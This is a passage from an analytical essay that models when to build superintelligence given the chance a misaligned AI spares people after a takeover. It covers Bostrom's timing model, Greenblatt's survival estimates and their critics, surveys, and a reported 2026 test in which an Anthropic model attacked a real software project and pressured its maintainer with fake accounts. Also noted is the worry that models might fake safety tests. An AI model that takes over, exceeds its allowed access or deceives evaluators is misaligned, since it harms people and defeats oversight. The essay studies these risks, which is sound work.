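Whether $s$ is a probability or a share also starts to matter. A 3 percent chance that everyone survives means a 97 percent chance of losing the whole million years. If the AI is instead certain to spare 3 percent of people, about 240 million would remain, and they could repopulate the Earth within a few centuries if the AI let them. On the impersonal view, the loss would be well under a tenth of a percent of the total. The commenter's argument against footnote 21 uses this difference, but it has the uncomfortable implication that an impersonal planner could regard the deaths of nearly eight billion people as a minor setback.

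Some people reject the impersonal view for reasons like this. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes giving extinction extraordinary moral weight and traces the idea to Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*. A commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper argues that counting 10²³ potential people makes the billions alive today a rounding error.

The largest effect of counting future people is to make delay matter much less. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year, a fifty-year delay would deprive 71 percent of the people now alive of their chance at a longer life. The same delay would shorten a million-year future by only 0.005 percent, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.005 percentage points. An impersonal planner might therefore accept a 97 percent risk if the alternative were never building superintelligence, but refuse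 to launch at a 1 percent risk if waiting could make the AI safer.

Waiting to launch AGI has its own dangers, such as nuclear war. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs these background dangers against the risk of launching, and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival would accept a higher risk.

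A planner can also take a position between the two views. The commenter who objected to footnote 21 reran Bostrom's timing model, assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the launch moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,000, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

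## Bostrom's launch-date model: how much sooner a chance of being spared says to build

The now-or-never test leaves out the option of building superintelligence later, once researchers have made it safer. Bostrom's timing model adds that option. Waiting has a downside in the model, because anyone who dies before the launch misses the chance of a much longer life.

As in the now-or-never test, a successful launch cuts everyone's yearly death rate from $m_0$ (1/40, or 2.5 percent) to $m_1$ (1/1,400). A launch today would kill everyone with probability $p_0$. Safety work lowers that risk by a fixed fraction $g$ each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate of $r = -\ln(1-g)$, so after $t$ years the risk is $p_0e^{-rt}$. The launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is

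$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right]$$

If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the planner launches immediately.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. In the first year, safety work raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5 percent of people die, but each had only about an even chance of a long life, so the loss is equivalent to about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly better. As the risk falls, each year of work reduces it by less, and the people who die lose a better chance of a long life. The yearly gain and loss become equal after 9.4 years, when the risk is down to 18.6 percent and both are about 2 points.

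The starting risk doesn't affect that 18.6 percent. A planner who starts at 80 percent waits 13.8 years for the risk to fall to the same level.

The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 0.8 percent of humanity a year, a third of the model's rate of 2.5 percent. That constant rate gives the right average lifespan, but most people die old, so fewer will die in the next decade than it implies. If the death rate averaged 1 percent during the wait, the planner would wait until the risk fell to 8 percent, which would take about 17 years.

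### Bringing the launch forward

The figures for survivors below extend Bostrom's model and are not his. With a survival credit of $k$, a takeover destroys only $1-k$ of the aligned value. The formula stays the same except that $p_0(1-k)$ replaces $p_0$, which brings the launch forward by

$$\frac{-\ln(1-k)}{r}\ \text{years}$$

This is the time safety work would have needed to cut the risk by the fraction $k$. If $k$ is 0.5, it is the time the risk takes to halve, which is 6.6 years when the risk falls by 10 percent a year and one year when it falls by 50 percent a year. The starting risk doesn't appear in the expression, so the shift is the same whether that risk is 50 or 95 percent, provided the planner still has a reason to wait. A planner who would have waited only eight months can't bring the launch forward by 6.6 years, so they launch immediately.

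In the example, a credit of 0.5 cuts the best delay from 9.4 years to 2.8. The takeover risk at launch doubles from 18.6 to 37.3 percent, because a credit of $k$ divides both this risk and the cutoff in the now-or-never choice by $1-k$. If the credit is above 0.63, the planner launches immediately.

But a credit of 0.5 is very generous. It would mean, for example, that half of humanity survived the takeover and lived for another 1,400 years. If half survive and live for another 40 years, a normal remaining lifespan, $k$ is 20/1,400, or 0.014, and the launch date is about seven weeks earlier.

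Even if everyone were certain to survive a takeover and live an ordinary life, the planner would still wait 9.1 years. In the now-or-never test, the same certainty makes any risk of takeover acceptable, but the timing planner compares launching now with a safer launch later. A takeover would leave people the years they already had but end their chance of gaining the other 1,360.

These results treat the 50 percent as a risk of takeover. If it is instead a forecast of extinction, as Bostrom's P(doom) is, allowing for survivors delays the launch. For example, at an extinction risk of 20 percent, his planner waits eight months. If half of takeovers spare everyone, the takeover risk is 40 percent, so 20 of the 80 percentage points that the model counted as success are takeovers that people survive. If the survivors live ordinary lives, the best delay rises to 7.1 years.

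### How discounting enlarges the shift

Without discounting, the 40 years of an ordinary life are worth 3 percent of the aligned value. A 3 percent discount rate raises that share to 56 percent, because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries. An even chance of surviving with an ordinary life then gives a credit of 0.28, half of 0.56, and makes the launch about three years earlier.

| Discount rate | Ordinary life as a share of aligned value | Best delay, no survivors | Best delay, half survive with ordinary lives | Launch moves forward by |
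|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 7 weeks |
| 1.5% | 39% | 10.4 years | 8.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 3% | 56% | 11.3 years | 8.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 5% | 68% | 12.5 years | 8.5 years | 3.9 years |

With no survivors, the delays match those Bostrom published, and discounting makes the planner wait longer because the long life that people might miss by dying too soon counts for less. When half survive, a 3 percent discount rate makes the planner launch a year earlier than with no discounting. Discounting still reduces the value of success, but it also reduces how much survivors lose by missing out on it.

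The shift can be much larger when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the planner with a 3 percent discount rate waits 29 years to launch. If people would have an even chance of surviving a misaligned takeover and living an ordinary life, the same planner launches immediately, because 29 years of work would remove only a quarter of the risk.

### Binder's rule for humanity as a whole

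Bostrom lists Binder's 2021 model among the forerunners of his own. Binder's planner cares about whether humanity survives and flourishes, and each year of waiting carries a risk, $\lambda$, that something other than AI wipes everyone out first. The planner should launch once the chance of success is growing at a proportional rate no higher than $\lambda$. If the risk from AI falls at rate $r$, the planner should launch when that risk reaches $\lambda/(\lambda+r)$.

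With a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year and an AI risk that falls by a tenth each year, the planner launches when the AI risk reaches 0.9 percent, which takes 38 years if it starts at 50 percent. If we replace the background extinction risk with the 2.5 percent death rate, the rule gives a launch risk of 19.2 percent, close to the 18.6 percent in the timing model. So most of the difference between the two models' results comes from whether waiting endangers humanity or only the people alive today. The remaining gap arises because Bostrom's planner also values the ordinary years people live while they wait.

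The formula for the shift also applies to Binder's planner, and a credit of 0.5 would again bring the launch forward by 6.6 years. But Binder counts only futures in which humanity achieves its potential, and survivors confined to Earth by a hostile AI would hardly have achieved it. If their future were worth a thousandth as much as an aligned one, the launch would move forward by less than four days.

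### Build quickly, then pause

Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of weaker ones and use its abilities in their work. They would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would slow again.

In one of his scenarios, the system already exists. The risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next twelve months, 5 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that. The planner discounts at 3 percent, is mildly risk-averse about years of life and expects each year under an aligned AI to be twice as good as a year now. The last column of the table adds survivors to this scenario.

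| Takeover risk when the system first exists | Best pause, no survivors | Best pause, half survive with ordinary lives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |

Survivors usually make little difference to the length of the pause, because many pauses end exactly when the risk starts falling more slowly. At a starting risk of 50 percent, waiting another year is well worth it if the risk falls by 25 percent that year but not if it falls by 5 percent, with or without survivors. Survivors shorten the pause more when it would otherwise end partway through a phase. If the risk fell by 10 percent a year instead of 5 during the five-year phase, the planner facing a 50 percent risk would pause for 4.1 years without survivors and 2.3 years with them.

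Survivors can matter more to how quickly the planner wants to develop the system. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away, the risk falls by only 5 percent a year until then, and the planner can speed up development. If the risk is 50 percent, the best plan is to develop the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, because the slow early progress on safety isn't worth the deaths during the wait, and faster progress can't start until the system exists. If the risk is 99 percent, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for another 5.7.

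If a misaligned AI would give half of humanity everything that an aligned one would, a 99 percent risk of takeover counts the same as a 49.5 percent risk of extinction. The planner then skips the five years of early safety work and pauses for 1.3 years, so the launch comes 1.3 years from now instead of 10.7. Skipping the early work accounts for about half of that change, and the shorter pause accounts for the rest.

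Bostrom summarises the general advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark (2026) of the AI company Anthropic writes that critics might compare a pause at the last moment to catching a falling knife, because stopping too early hurts and stopping too late does no good.

Competition also makes a late pause hard to carry out. Bostrom thinks the best kind may be for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra safety work, but he puts current leads at a few months. That might cover the 3.6-month pause. A pause of 1.3 years would require rivals to stop too, so a planner who rushed through development counting on it could lose both the early safety work and the work planned for the pause.

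### Waiting for a better takeover

So far, the survival credit has not depended on the launch date. But some safety work might make takeovers less deadly as well as less likely, which would give a planner who expects survivors another reason to wait.

Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals, describes this kind of work as a backup plan in case alignment fails. Researchers could try to make AIs less spiteful and more cooperative, or get them to care enough about people to leave humanity "a small utopia" while using the rest of the universe for themselves. The solar system is a negligible fraction of the resources an AI could reach, so even a weak concern for people might be enough.

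The planner wants to reduce $p(1-k)$, the expected loss from a takeover. A 10 percent cut in $1-k$ reduces it by as much as a 10 percent cut in the probability of takeover. That cut means raising the credit $k$ from 0 to 0.1, or from 0.9 to 0.91. The same small increase in $k$ therefore removes a larger share of the remaining expected loss for a planner who is already optimistic about survival.

The next table uses the earlier example, in which the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and there is no discounting. In the last column, safety work also cuts $1-k$ by a tenth each year.

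| Survival credit today | Best delay if the credit stays fixed | Best delay if safety work also raises it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 0.7 | none | 1.8 years |

For a planner who starts with no credit, the extra work acts like faster progress on alignment, so the danger reaches an acceptable level sooner. With a starting credit of 0.5 or 0.7, the danger is already close to acceptable, and the planner waits longer because each year of waiting now achieves more. This only partly offsets the case for launching sooner. With a starting credit of 0.5, no rate of improvement would justify waiting much beyond 4.2 years, which is less than half the delay if a takeover leaves no survivors.

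People disagree about whether anyone could do this work without also solving alignment. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that cares about everything good except novelty. They think engineers skilled enough to build it could almost certainly stop it from taking over before they had finished. If so, the credit would rise mainly in worlds where takeovers were already unlikely, and applying the higher credit to other worlds would be a mistake.

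That argument is strong against hopes of instilling nearly all human values, but the backup plan needs much less. Forethought suggests that a willingness to accept correction might be unnatural and hard to train, while a lack of spite or some wish for people to do well might be common under certain kinds of training. This seems plausible but would be very hard to check, because researchers can't safely put an AI in a situation where humans have lost control. They would have to hope that its behaviour in ordinary tests carried over. They could train several models and deploy the one that seemed kindest. Forethought calls this a "hail-mary effort", partly because the models might work out what the tests were for and fake their answers.

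The work could also backfire. According to Redwood Research, misaligned AIs might develop preferences about humans because humans were so prominent in their training, and might want to kill people or change them beyond recognition without their consent. Training an AI to care about people could make such preferences more likely if the training only partly worked. A planner would need some evidence that the work was raising the survival credit before counting it as a reason to wait.

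## Greenblatt's estimate of who survives a takeover, and those who dispute it

Many of the examples so far set the chance of being spared, $s$, at 50 percent. Ryan Greenblatt reaches about the same figure in notes that Redwood Research published in 2025. He guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of the people alive at the time will die, and that there is a 25 percent chance that nobody survives. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but he gives a number for almost every step, so readers can see what the result depends on.

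### What counts as dying

Greenblatt uses "misaligned takeover" in much the same sense as the earlier sections, but he excludes AIs controlled by some other group of humans, and AIs that gain power through deals with people and largely keep those deals. His estimate would therefore not cover some of the voluntary handovers that Growiec and Prettner describe.

Greenblatt defines death more broadly than usual. He includes changing people without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as dying, or so thoroughly that they become someone else, as when an AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. He also includes uploading (scanning a brain and running it as software), unless the person agrees to it or would be fine with it on reflection. Extinction means that every human is dead, in this sense, because of the takeover and within 300 years of it.

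A survivor in Greenblatt's sense is therefore still recognisably the same person, but need not be free, comfortable or even on Earth.

### Three causes of death

In Greenblatt's estimate, industrial expansion causes the most deaths. An AI that held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive would keep building until it had, for example, boiled the oceans or taken the planet apart for materials. Greenblatt expects this would kill everyone as a side effect.

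Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep its expansion from killing people, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. That gives people about a 70 percent chance of protection (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). The AI might also have a strong motive, which he considers 30 percent likely, or might not want to expand quickly. Allowing for both, he estimates a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

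People could also die in the takeover itself. Weak AIs would have more reason to kill than strong ones, because they would be less sure of winning, or of staying in power, with billions of people still alive. Failed takeover attempts might also kill many people. But an AI that killed fewer people might find it easier to keep human allies for a while. Greenblatt guesses that if expansion doesn't wipe everyone out, the takeover kills a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction.

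Greenblatt did not make his estimate of deaths higher partly because human coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. A reader objected that coup leaders need people to rule over and AIs would not. Greenblatt replied that rulers of countries whose wealth is mostly in minerals also need very few citizens, and that keeping a coup bloodless is often the plotters' best strategy.

The last cause is an active wish to kill people or remake them against their will, which an AI might pick up from training. Greenblatt gives this an 8 percent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 percent chance of causing extinction.

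| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Share of people it kills on average |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 4% | about 6%* |
| All three (Greenblatt's totals) | about 25% | about 50% |

*Greenblatt gives no average here. This figure assumes that "many deaths" short of extinction means half of humanity.

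The estimates for the three causes are consistent with the totals. If the causes are independent, the chance that somebody survives all three is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 78 percent, and the share of people who survive is 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.94, or 49 percent.

Greenblatt's estimate gives two values of $s$. The right value is 50 percent for someone alive today who wants to know their own chances, and 75 percent for a planner who mainly wants humanity to continue, assuming the survivors could rebuild. On his figures, a 3 percent risk of extinction implies a 12 percent risk of takeover.

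Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about these numbers, such as whether a takeover would kill 25 or 90 percent of people, should change what people do. That makes sense on the impersonal view, since humans lose control of the long-run future either way, but on the person-affecting view, that difference is most of what is at stake in a takeover.

### What it would cost to keep people alive

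The 85 percent figure depends on how little the AI would have to give up to keep people alive. Greenblatt suggests that it could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. The AI would lose some resources by waiting, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of what it could eventually use.

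Keeping the Earth liveable would take more of the AI's resources than building shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Uploading everyone might take only a trillionth. An AI with very little concern for people might well choose one of the options that use fewer resources, and many of Greenblatt's survivors could then spend their lives in a shelter on a ruined planet. Combining his 50 percent with a survivor payoff that assumes an ordinary life on half of today's income would therefore be a mistake.

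The AI's motive for sparing people could come from its own preferences or from trade. It might keep its makers alive because it expects an alien civilisation it meets later to reward it for doing so. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. For example, a civilisation that had solved alignment might simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that treat people kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might then spare people. In reply to a reader, Greenblatt guessed that 60 percent of his estimate rested on trade and 40 percent on the AI's own kindness.

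Paul Christiano made much of this case two years earlier, in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year. Human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment and respecting gods most of their members are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano could accept that the chance of an AI caring slightly about humans was as low as 50 percent, but not 10 percent, because he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify so much confidence that it wouldn't care.

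Christiano's overall estimate was that a takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. Greenblatt's 50 percent measures something different. A takeover that kills billions, as in Christiano's estimate, might leave billions of others alive or no one.

Greenblatt also commented on Soares's post in 2023, with higher estimates than he gives now. He put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, and the chance of extinction in those cases at two thirds, which makes extinction 33 percent likely if AI takes over. In a later edit, he lowered the chance of killing more than 99 percent to perhaps 20 percent. His 2025 estimate for extinction alone is 25 percent. He made these changes without any actual takeover to learn from, which suggests that such estimates are not very firm.

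### Cheap is not free

Soares and Greenblatt agree that an AI that doesn't care about people at all would kill everyone. Like Growiec and Prettner, Soares expects it to take the energy that people need, including the Sun's light. It would also want to stop humanity from building a rival superintelligence. One commenter replies to the last point that even several AI guards for every human would use a negligible share of the AI's resources. But an AI would still need some reason to guard people rather than kill them.

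Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Soares work. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. Asking a superintelligence to let that light through, he writes, is like asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for 77 dollars of his 170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it but won't send the money unless he wants to. Humanity couldn't count on buying the sunlight with its labour either. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the weaker party may still not earn enough to live on, as happened to horses when cars arrived.

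This is a good argument against people who expect the size of the solar system to protect them, and Yudkowsky says at the end that he is refuting only that claim. It doesn't apply to Greenblatt's argument, which assumes an AI that very slightly wants to keep people alive. Yudkowsky helps that argument by noting how little energy people need. A human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would be enough for everyone.

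The main disagreement is over where the slight concern would come from. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. If so, the AIs that take over will be the ones whose makers failed at both. Greenblatt expects a small preference to appear by default, as it did in humans. His critics answer that humans are a single example, with a history of needing allies and trading favours that AI training doesn't repeat. Christiano thinks the details of human evolution are a reason not to rely too heavily on the human case, but that they don't show kindness is rare or justify near certainty that AIs will lack it.

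### From slight concern to survival

Even an AI that cares slightly about humans might not spare them. One reader of Greenblatt's notes compares the choice to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 percent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but still choose one more galaxy over the humans.

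Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, one that leads an agent to give up a small fraction of whatever it has. Few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain an extra galaxy. But he concedes that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep humans alive. His 85 percent estimate therefore depends on what kind of concern AIs will have, as well as whether they will have any. He also admits that people and organisations almost never act on very small priorities that are unrelated to their other work, even when these take few resources, though he thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better.

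An AI might also care about humans but prefer improved ones. Soares and Christiano argue about this in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Soares says he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could spend the money on helping them to "ascend" and learn the meaning of friendship. An AI with similar feelings about people might turn them into something they would never have agreed to become. Christiano answers that most people would try something else if they found that their help horrified the creatures they were helping, and that they could leave the creatures alone if all else failed.

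Much depends on whether the AI values humans as good things to have around or feels bound not to harm whoever already exists. An AI with the first attitude could probably design something it liked better than humans, which wouldn't matter to an AI with the second. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects AIs to learn the second attitude from human culture, because so much of that culture involves respect for others' boundaries. This attitude seems more likely to lead to human survival, although some participants in these debates doubt that even human respect for weaker creatures would last through centuries of reflection.

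Competition could stop AIs from acting on either kind of concern. AIs as a whole would lose almost nothing from a month's delay, but if several are racing for territory, a few days' lead could win one of them a much larger share. An AI that stopped to build shelters might lose to one that didn't. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Greenblatt lists such conflict, along with AIs being too impatient to accept a delay, among the reasons a slight motive to spare humans might not be enough. Soares doubts that there would be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead, but that wouldn't protect humans if the winner doesn't care whether they survive.

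### How much rests on the 85 percent

We can use Greenblatt's numbers to estimate what follows if his critics are right about slight concern but he is right about everything else, though this calculation is not his. If AIs without any concern kill everyone, the 50 percent of people who survive are all in the 85 percent of takeovers in which the AI cares at least slightly. About 59 percent of people (50/85) therefore survive in those takeovers.

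If we reject trade with aliens and simulators as too speculative, survival depends only on the AI's own kindness, which Greenblatt thinks has a roughly 50 percent chance or a little more. The share of people who survive then falls from 50 to about 29 percent, and the chance of extinction rises from 25 to about 56 percent. One reader found Greenblatt's basic argument reasonable but still couldn't put the chance that an AI would care slightly about humans above 10 to 15 percent, and most of that came from trade with aliens. At 12.5 percent, the midpoint of that range, about 7 percent of people survive.

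If every AI were certain to care slightly, the share would rise only to 59 percent, because slight concern does little to prevent deaths in the takeover itself. Reaching 90 percent would require AIs that cared a lot about people, or were so powerful that they could take over without hurting anyone. The risk cutoffs in the earlier sections rise steeply only when $s$ is close to 1, and none of Greenblatt's arguments supports a value that high.

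### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Greenblatt gives a lot of weight to takeovers that kill some people and spare others. The researcher John Clark Levin argued in 2026 that such outcomes are unlikely and that a superintelligence will probably kill either very few people or everyone.

One of his reasons is that people would fight back desperately if, for example, they saw the oceans starting to boil. Either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He also argues that societies absorb damage well until their defences fail, after which deaths soar, as they do in a pandemic once hospitals are full. He compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board. He thinks only a narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would kill half of humanity, just as only a narrow range of speeds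 and angles would kill half of the passengers.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because passengers on one plane all crash together, while people are spread across a planet, and wars and epidemics have usually killed only some of them. The argument about resistance is better. It suggests that an AI whose industrial expansion wrecks the Earth could collect everyone first only if people were already helpless.

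Levin gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent, and a 29 percent chance that it leaves humanity extinct or reduced to a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo. He concludes that a takeover would kill 89 percent of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 50 percent.

But the two figures seem to cover different events. Levin's 89 percent follows if the 8 and 29 percent include every takeover and the middle group, the 8 percent, loses half of humanity on average ((29 + 4)/37 ≈ 0.89). On that reading, an AI that seized power without killing anyone doesn't count as a takeover. If 10 of the remaining 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed no one, the average would fall to about 70 percent. So part of the disagreement with Greenblatt may be over which outcomes to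 call a takeover.

### What surveys have asked

Surveys could show what informed people believe about $s$, but most ask about extinction and loss of control together. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models one such question, the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 percent, and 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, their median was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, and their answers varied much more. Kauk suspects that the models mostly repeat published human opinion, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

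*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. It counts any one of them as a final catastrophe but doesn't estimate their probabilities.

Other forecasters sort outcomes by the number of deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 10 percent if AI progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. These figures omit takeovers that kill fewer people and include disasters in which no AI takes control, such as a war fought with AI weapons.

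An older tournament, reported in 2023, used the same threshold and also asked about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. The median expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record at predicting events, gave 2.13 and 0.38 percent. For experts, these medians imply that 25 percent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and for superforecasters, about 18 percent. The experts' ratio happens to match Greenblatt's 25 percent, but it applies only to catastrophes that have already killed a tenth of humanity, and including bloodless takeovers would lower it.

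A follow-up to the tournament, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. A reader complained that its criteria for existential catastrophe would miss a takeover in which AIs killed billions but left a reasonable number of people alive with a very small share of the world's resources. Such a takeover is close to the middle of Greenblatt's range of outcomes.

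Only the informal *Quick polls on AGI doom*, from December 2025, asked separately about mass death and about disempowerment without it. The median was 15 percent for each. This is only weak evidence that about half of takeovers avoid mass death, because the first question had 12 answers and the second no more than seven, and medians from different groups can't properly be added. One respondent put mass death at 15 percent and disempowerment without it at 60, largely because they couldn't imagine a superintelligence taking direction from humans for long. In the same polls, about 80 percent of the 21 people who defined "doom" did not include nonlethal disempowerment, so many quoted p(doom) figures may leave out the takeovers that people survive.

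### Whether stated concern governs conduct

Greenblatt's argument holds only if the AI's concern for people affects what it does. Researchers can't test a superintelligence, but they can compare current models' statements about harming people with their behavior.

Some evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it tried to get malicious code into a real software project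 and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt did no harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results, though less often. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the original run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

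These results make a model's kind words weaker evidence that a successor would spare people. They also show that a model that cares about people could still harm them if it persuades itself that nobody real is involved, because it then never weighs the harm. An AI in the middle of a takeover might reason similarly, particularly if it suspected it was in a simulation. Greenblatt's acausal trade argument relies on the same suspicion to make AIs behave better.

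However, these results can't be used to estimate $s$. In the test, holding back meant giving up another way to finish the task after the model's earlier attempts had failed. Greenblatt's argument is about AIs that would give up almost nothing by holding back. A closer experiment would offer models a harmful option and a harmless one that was very slightly worse for the task, and check whether they reliably chose the harmless one. Even a good result would come from models that humans still control and can retrain, while $s$ depends on AIs that have escaped that control. The test also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases, and pressuring a software maintainer is far less serious than killing anyone.

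### The estimates side by side

The figures below are all chances or shares of survival, so a 25 percent chance of extinction appears as 75 percent. They are conditional on a misaligned takeover, except where noted in the last column.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt for Redwood Research, 2025 | 75% | Chance that anyone survives |
| Greenblatt for Redwood Research, 2025 | 50% | Share of people who survive |
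| Greenblatt's 2023 comment | 67% | Chance that anyone survives |
| Greenblatt's 2023 comment, as revised | 80% | Chance that at least 1% of people survive |
| Christiano's 2023 comment | about 50% | Neither: the chance that a takeover doesn't kill billions |
| Sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes | 10–15% | Neither: the chance that the AI cares slightly, and so roughly a ceiling on the chance that anyone survives |
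| Yudkowsky and Soares | no figure; they expect everyone to die | Chance that anyone survives |
| Levin, 2026 | 11% | Share of people who survive, apparently leaving out takeovers that kill under 1% |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom*, 2025 | about 50% | Neither: the chance that a takeover avoids mass death, from a handful of answers |
| Experts in the 2023 tournament | 75% | Chance that at least 5,000 people survive an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, with or without a takeover |
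| Superforecasters in the 2023 tournament | 82% | The same |

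## Overestimating the chance of being spared, and fates worse than death

Estimates of $s$, the chance of being spared, run from zero to about three quarters, so anyone who relies on one of them could be badly wrong. In the example where the status quo is worth 100, aligned AI is worth 110 and a survivor's life is worth 80, a planner who believes $s$ is 0.9 accepts a takeover risk of up to 26.3 percent. If $s$ is really 0.1, a takeover is worth 8 instead of 72, and building at that risk has an expected value of 110 − 0.263 × 102 = 83.2, which is 16.8 less than the value of refusing.

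A planner who makes the opposite mistake, believing the chance of being spared is 0.1 when it is 0.9, refuses any risk above 9.8 percent. Building at that risk would actually have yielded 106.3, so the planner forgoes at most 6.3 through this error.

The losses differ because a planner who refuses to build can lose only the gain from success, which is 10, while a planner who builds can lose everything people already have. If one cutoff is $x$ times the other, the worst loss from building too readily is $10(x-1)$ and the worst loss from refusing too readily is $10(1-1/x)$. The first loss is always $x$ times the second, and here $x$ is 2.7.

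Overestimating $s$, the chance of being spared, can lose a planner more than underestimating it, and the gap is wider for planners who are already optimistic. In the extension of Growiec and Prettner's baseline model, raising $s$ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from 2.7 to 22 percent. A planner who believes $s$ is 0.99 when it is really 0.9 can lose seven times the gain from success. A planner who makes the opposite error forgoes at most 88 percent of that gain.

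These are worst cases, and they occur at different levels of risk. If the real risk of takeover is 11 percent, wrongly building loses 1.2 and wrongly refusing loses 5.8, so the pessimist's mistake is worse. The two losses are equal at 14.3 percent, and above that the optimist's mistake is worse. Below 9.8 percent or above 26.3 percent, both planners make the same choice, so the error does no harm.

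The asymmetry almost disappears in Bostrom's undiscounted now-or-never test. If survivors live ordinary lives, the cutoff is 97.4 percent when $s$ is 0.1 and 99.7 percent when $s$ is 0.9, and either mistake loses at most about 32 years of life expectancy.

### Launching too early or waiting too long

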